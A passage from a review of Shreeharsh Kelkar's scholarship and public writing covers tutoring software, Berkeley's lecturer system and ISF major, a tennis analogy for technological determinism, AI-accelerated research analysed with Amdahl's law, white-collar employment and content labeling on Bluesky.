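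Koedinger also valued the software because researchers using a large system can repeat a teaching strategy exactly, test it against another and quickly see which works better, which they can't do with a classroom teacher. Teachers may have gained authority over the lesson, but the researchers could still experiment across many schools at once, and so kept their claim to know what works.

The learning scientists therefore don't fit neatly into Kelkar's earlier category of tool-makers, who claim only to build what others will use. Unlike edX's managers, the tutor makers built their product around a theory of learning and openly claimed to be experts on it, yet they gave teachers more control. Teachers can also argue more easily with a company that is open about its theory of teaching.

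Kelkar's account is weaker on why the tutors succeeded. He shows that the makers made concessions to teachers and that schools then bought the product, but other things could have persuaded the schools. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, pushed schools toward programs backed by scientific research, and the Carnegie Mellon group had been evaluating its tutors for years. A comparison with tutoring companies that failed would help to separate these causes, as would a look at buyers who don't depend on schoolteachers, such as the US Navy. Education Week describes a Navy tutoring program whose trainees attempted harder problems than people trained in other ways.

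"Success" in Kelkar's title also refers mainly to sales, grants and survival, rather than to whether students learned more. On learning, Anderson and colleagues reported that early evaluations usually, but not always, showed significant gains. Koedinger (2016) contrasts the tutors with MOOCs because the tutors had reached millions of students, most of whom finished the course. That comparison overstates the tutors' advantage, because students can quit a free online course but can't simply stop attending a compulsory algebra class.

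### Beyond education

"From Programming to Platform Expertise: Technical Reformers and the Reinvention of Institutions," Kelkar's most recent scholarly publication covered here, is again about platforms. It is one of 17 chapters in *Just Code* (Yost and Con Diaz, 2025), a book on how software, law and social norms distribute power. The chapter originated in an October 2020 symposium, where Kelkar spoke about "technology reformers" and "the platformization of institutions," according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *Program*.

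Judging by the two titles, Kelkar extends the dissertation's argument from universities to institutions in general. He also seems to shift attention from platform companies to people who want to reform institutions with technology, and whose expertise is no longer just in programming. This broader argument needs evidence from outside education. Hospitals and courts have their own professionals and legal duties, and may resist a reformer's software better than university instructors could. A grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation made the book free to read online, so readers can check how far Kelkar addresses this difficulty.

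Kelkar has also been working on a book about MOOCs, data and educational expertise. Its publication is unconfirmed.

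## Teaching at Berkeley and public writing on AI and expertise

Kelkar wrote the articles on AI and tutoring systems while working as a lecturer. The University of California hires lecturers to teach and does not expect them to do research, according to UC Merced's *Non-Senate Faculty*. They work under a union contract that applies on every campus, and they do not belong to the Academic Senate, through which professors share in running the university.

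New lecturers work on fixed appointments, typically of one year, then two, then three. The university holds an "excellence review" in a lecturer's twelfth semester in the same department. Lecturers who pass become continuing lecturers from the thirteenth semester if the department still needs their teaching. Their appointments have no end date, and the university can end them only by giving notice under the contract's layoff rules, as the lecturers' union, UC-AFT, explains in *Sixth Year Excellence Review*. They do not have tenure or a right to any particular course. Before the union negotiated this arrangement in 2003, lecturers who had taught for six years worked on three-year contracts. The University of California's *Non-Senate Instructional (IX)* (2025), the contract that ran until June 30, 2026, also provides for promotion to senior continuing lecturer.

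Kelkar was teaching at Berkeley by fall 2017, since UC Berkeley's *About the Program* lists a course taught by Kelkar that term. The date of appointment is unconfirmed. If Kelkar started that semester and taught without a break, the excellence review would have come in spring 2023 and the continuing appointment that fall.

### A major that students design

Kelkar teaches in the Interdisciplinary Studies Field (ISF), a major for undergraduates whose questions don't fit in one department. Each student proposes a research program that draws on at least three disciplines, and a faculty adviser has to approve it. According to UC Berkeley's *Interdisciplinary Studies*, the proposal can't duplicate an existing major and has to lead to a question the student can answer in one semester of hard work.

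A student interested in delivery drivers who work through phone apps might combine sociology, economics and city planning. The student would take at least six advanced courses in those fields, along with a required course on Karl Marx, Max Weber and other founders of social theory, a second course in theory and methods, and a class on research methods, and would finish with a 40-page thesis. Graduating with honors would also require a second reader from the Academic Senate, a role that a lecturer can't fill.

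Kelkar's The Social Life of Computing is one option for the second theory course. Students use history and ethnography to study how particular groups of people have developed and used computers. The course always covers technical details together with how people organized the work around them. Berkeley first listed it for fall 2017, and its later catalogues list it for every spring from 2021 to 2025.

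Kelkar is also listed as the instructor of Interdisciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence. The course description contrasts advocates who think software will soon do creative jobs with critics who call this hype and other critics who fear it is nearly true. Students examine these claims and ask how different societies have understood intelligence. UC Berkeley's *Interdisciplinary Studies Field Major (ISF)* lists the course only for spring 2019, and the later catalogue adds no other term. Berkeley therefore seems not to have offered it again, even though ChatGPT has since made its subject much more pressing.

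The research methods class covers interviews, questionnaires, sampling and statistical thinking, and helps students settle on a thesis topic. The catalogue does not name an instructor. Kelkar's version has a module on time-series charts, which are a good subject for students of technology because they are easy to misread. Someone who marks the date of an invention on a chart of wages can easily mistake every later change in wages for an effect of the invention.

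Kelkar wrote about ChatGPT in college writing in a May 2025 newsletter post. The subject matters to ISF because its students finish with a long thesis, and a language model can now draft much of one. Students must explain their project to an adviser and then in two seminars before they hand in the thesis, which gives ISF some protection. A student who had not done the reading would find those conversations difficult, but a model can also help students prepare for them, so the protection depends on how closely instructors question them.

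### Tennis and technological change

Teachers of the history of technology have to explain why the future looks uncertain but the past looks inevitable. In *Teaching (Non)Technological Determinism*, a post for the CASTAC blog Platypus, Kelkar suggests that students may already know this contrast from watching sport.

The example is the 2011 US Open semifinal between Novak Djokovic and Roger Federer. Djokovic lost the first two sets and won the next two. In the fifth, Federer led 5–3 and was serving at 40–15, which gave him two match points. On the first, Djokovic swung hard at a decent serve and hit a clean winner. On the second, Federer's shot struck the top of the net and fell back on his own side. Djokovic took that game and the next three, and won the set 7–5.

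Afterward, Djokovic described the return as a gamble he had to take. Federer called it a lucky shot by a player who had mentally given up.

Players and commentators call such a moment a "key point," one that seems to have decided the match. They can often sense one coming but can identify it for certain only when the match is over. If Djokovic had lost the next point, people would have remembered his return as a fluke, and the key to the match would have been the earlier game in which Federer broke his serve.

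A rival explanation is that the more talented player wins. Kelkar compares this to technological determinism, the view that a technology spreads because it is better at producing something people want, such as profit or efficiency. In the key-point theory, which Kelkar attributes to STS scholars, a technology spreads because some group used whatever means it had to persuade or defeat its opponents at a crucial moment.

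Kelkar argues that the people involved in a key point in history should have at least a dim sense that different futures are at stake, and that one group's victory should set a particular future in motion. Historians can identify key points only in retrospect, and may have to revise their choices as new events occur. Barry Goldwater's defeat in the 1964 presidential election looks important now because of the conservative movement that grew after it, though few of his opponents noticed the movement at the time.

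The decision at edX to offer a very large number of courses meets these conditions well. Its leaders knew they were choosing between two kinds of organization, and the engineers gained from the choice while the Fellows lost.

The comparison is good for teaching because students can replay the match and see how easily it could have gone the other way. As a theory, it has a problem with hindsight, because every match has a last point that the loser might have won, and a historian who knows the result can always find a turning point. Kelkar's requirement that people sensed the stakes at the time helps somewhat, if the historian looks for letters or minutes written before anyone knew the outcome. The Goldwater example weakens that requirement, since Kelkar needed only one side to have understood what was happening.

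Talent and key points are also less opposed than Kelkar suggests in the essay. He notices that Djokovic was talking only about matches between "two top players" when he said that a couple of points decide the winner. A player who wins 55 percent of points, each independent of the last, wins about 62 percent of games. The advantage is larger in games than in points, but the weaker player still wins more than a third of the games. Kelkar accepts something like this when he says that Federer's matches against Tomas Berdych were more predictable than those against Djokovic.

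Applied to technology, this would mean that product quality decides the outcome when one option is far better than the others, and that negotiation matters more when the options are close. Pocket calculators replaced slide rules in almost every country, regardless of local politics. Kelkar concludes that events are both contingent and patterned, which allows for such cases, but he does not explain in the essay how to tell them from close contests.

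### Programs building programs

A March 2025 post in Kelkar's newsletter is about artificial general intelligence (A.G.I.), usually defined as AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Kelkar argues that successful technologies do not come from "programs building programs," and that the effects of AI depend on what products companies make from it and how organizations use them.

The first claim opposes a common argument for sudden change. Suppose a program becomes good enough at AI research to help design a better program. The better program can do more of the research, so progress speeds up with each round. If Kelkar is right, this cycle stalls because a successful technology needs much more than other programs can contribute.

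Since then, programs have become far better at this work. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. It has also assessed how much this research had sped up by October 2026 at Anthropic, a leading AI company, so evaluators now look for the cycle inside companies.

If Kelkar meant that programs cannot do much of the building, the claim has held up poorly. A more defensible version is that building is only part of making a technology succeed. Somebody also has to find out what customers need, arrange money and computers, and persuade institutions to change how they work, and a program can get better at research without doing any of these things.

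A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much the remaining work could matter. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/k]

If 80 percent of the work goes ten times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80 percent instantly, the project would go at most five times faster. If AI could take over 95 percent of the work, that limit would rise to 20 times.

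This supports Kelkar's point that the slow human parts of innovation matter, but not the conclusion that programs can't drive progress. A fivefold speedup would be an enormous change. The cycle also requires only programs that speed up research on the next program, not ones that can run a company or win over a school district. METR's report is evidence that programs are quickly getting better at such research. To defend the original claim, Kelkar would have to identify a step in AI research that models can neither do nor speed up.

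### Deployment and office jobs

Kelkar's second claim, about products and deployment, could be true even if programs do build better programs. It continues the argument of *How (Not) to Talk about AI* that companies rearrange work around the technology. For example, two insurers might buy the same model, and one might have its claims staff use it to handle more cases while the other stops replacing staff who leave. Measuring the model's ability would not reveal this difference.

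The main white-collar industries in the United States have been losing jobs since late 2022, after steady growth in the 2010s, according to *Axios Macro* (2026), a February summary from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. These industries include finance, information and professional services. Together they account for over 40 percent of the country's GDP, and they have kept expanding while employing fewer people.

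This pattern fits Kelkar's claim fairly well, because companies that produce more with fewer people have usually changed how they organize work. But it doesn't show that AI was the main reason. The summary lists corrections to pandemic overhiring and general streamlining as causes alongside automation. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so companies had little time to reorganize around it before the decline began.

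Press coverage of the job market has been divided. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* lists an October 2026 Business Insider article about white-collar business thriving as its jobs dried up, and a September 2026 article in which The Economist announced an AI jobs boom in the headline.

None of this evidence tests whether AI's effect on jobs depends on how companies deploy it, since Kelkar's claim is compatible with large job losses or with none. A better test would compare companies in the same industry that had the same models available but used them differently. If their hiring diverged and stayed apart, Kelkar would be right. A determinist would expect the differences to disappear after a few years, as competition pushed slower companies to copy the cheapest arrangement. The claim may also weaken as AI agents improve, because a program that can take over a whole job requires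 less rearranging of work than one that does a few tasks.

### Expertise in public disputes

Kelkar has also written about experts outside the workplace. The essay "Three Perspectives on 'Fake News'" opened a CASTAC series after Donald Trump's victory in the 2016 election. According to Kelkar's CASTAC profile, *Shreeharsh Kelkar*, it begins with worries about "filter bubbles" and people who refuse to accept facts, and what these mean for liberal democracy. Such worries had been around for years, mostly among intellectuals and in business, but came under one label with the election. The series aimed to examine both the false stories and the public discussion about them. In the later essay on surveillance capitalism, Kelkar similarly asked whether critics had described technology companies correctly.

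In August 2025, the newsletter discussed democracy versus technocracy, or government by experts. Another post, *How do you solve a problem like Bluesky?*, is about a smaller case of the same problem, who should moderate a social network. Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, lets independent groups label posts and accounts. Users choose which groups to follow, and the app can then hide the labeled posts or cover them with a warning. Kelkar presents this as a way to trade off speech against reach, because a person can keep posting but fewer people see the posts. The model has run into problems, and Kelkar suggests that the solution may be "old-fashioned standardization."

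Standards could help where groups use the same word differently. Suppose one group applies "spam" to any account that posts 50 links a day, while another applies it only to accounts that sell something. The first group could label a local newspaper's account as spam when the second would not, and a reader who saw the label would not know what the newspaper had done. With a shared definition, the reader would know, and the newspaper could show that the label was wrong if it was.

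Agreeing on a definition of "misinformation" or "harassment" would be much harder. People who distrust the labelers will probably also distrust the committee that writes the standard. Standardization would also take away some of the choice that attracted users to independent labeling. The groups could avoid part of this difficulty by standardizing their procedures instead. Each could keep its own definition of harassment but would have to publish it, give a reason for every label and hear appeals.
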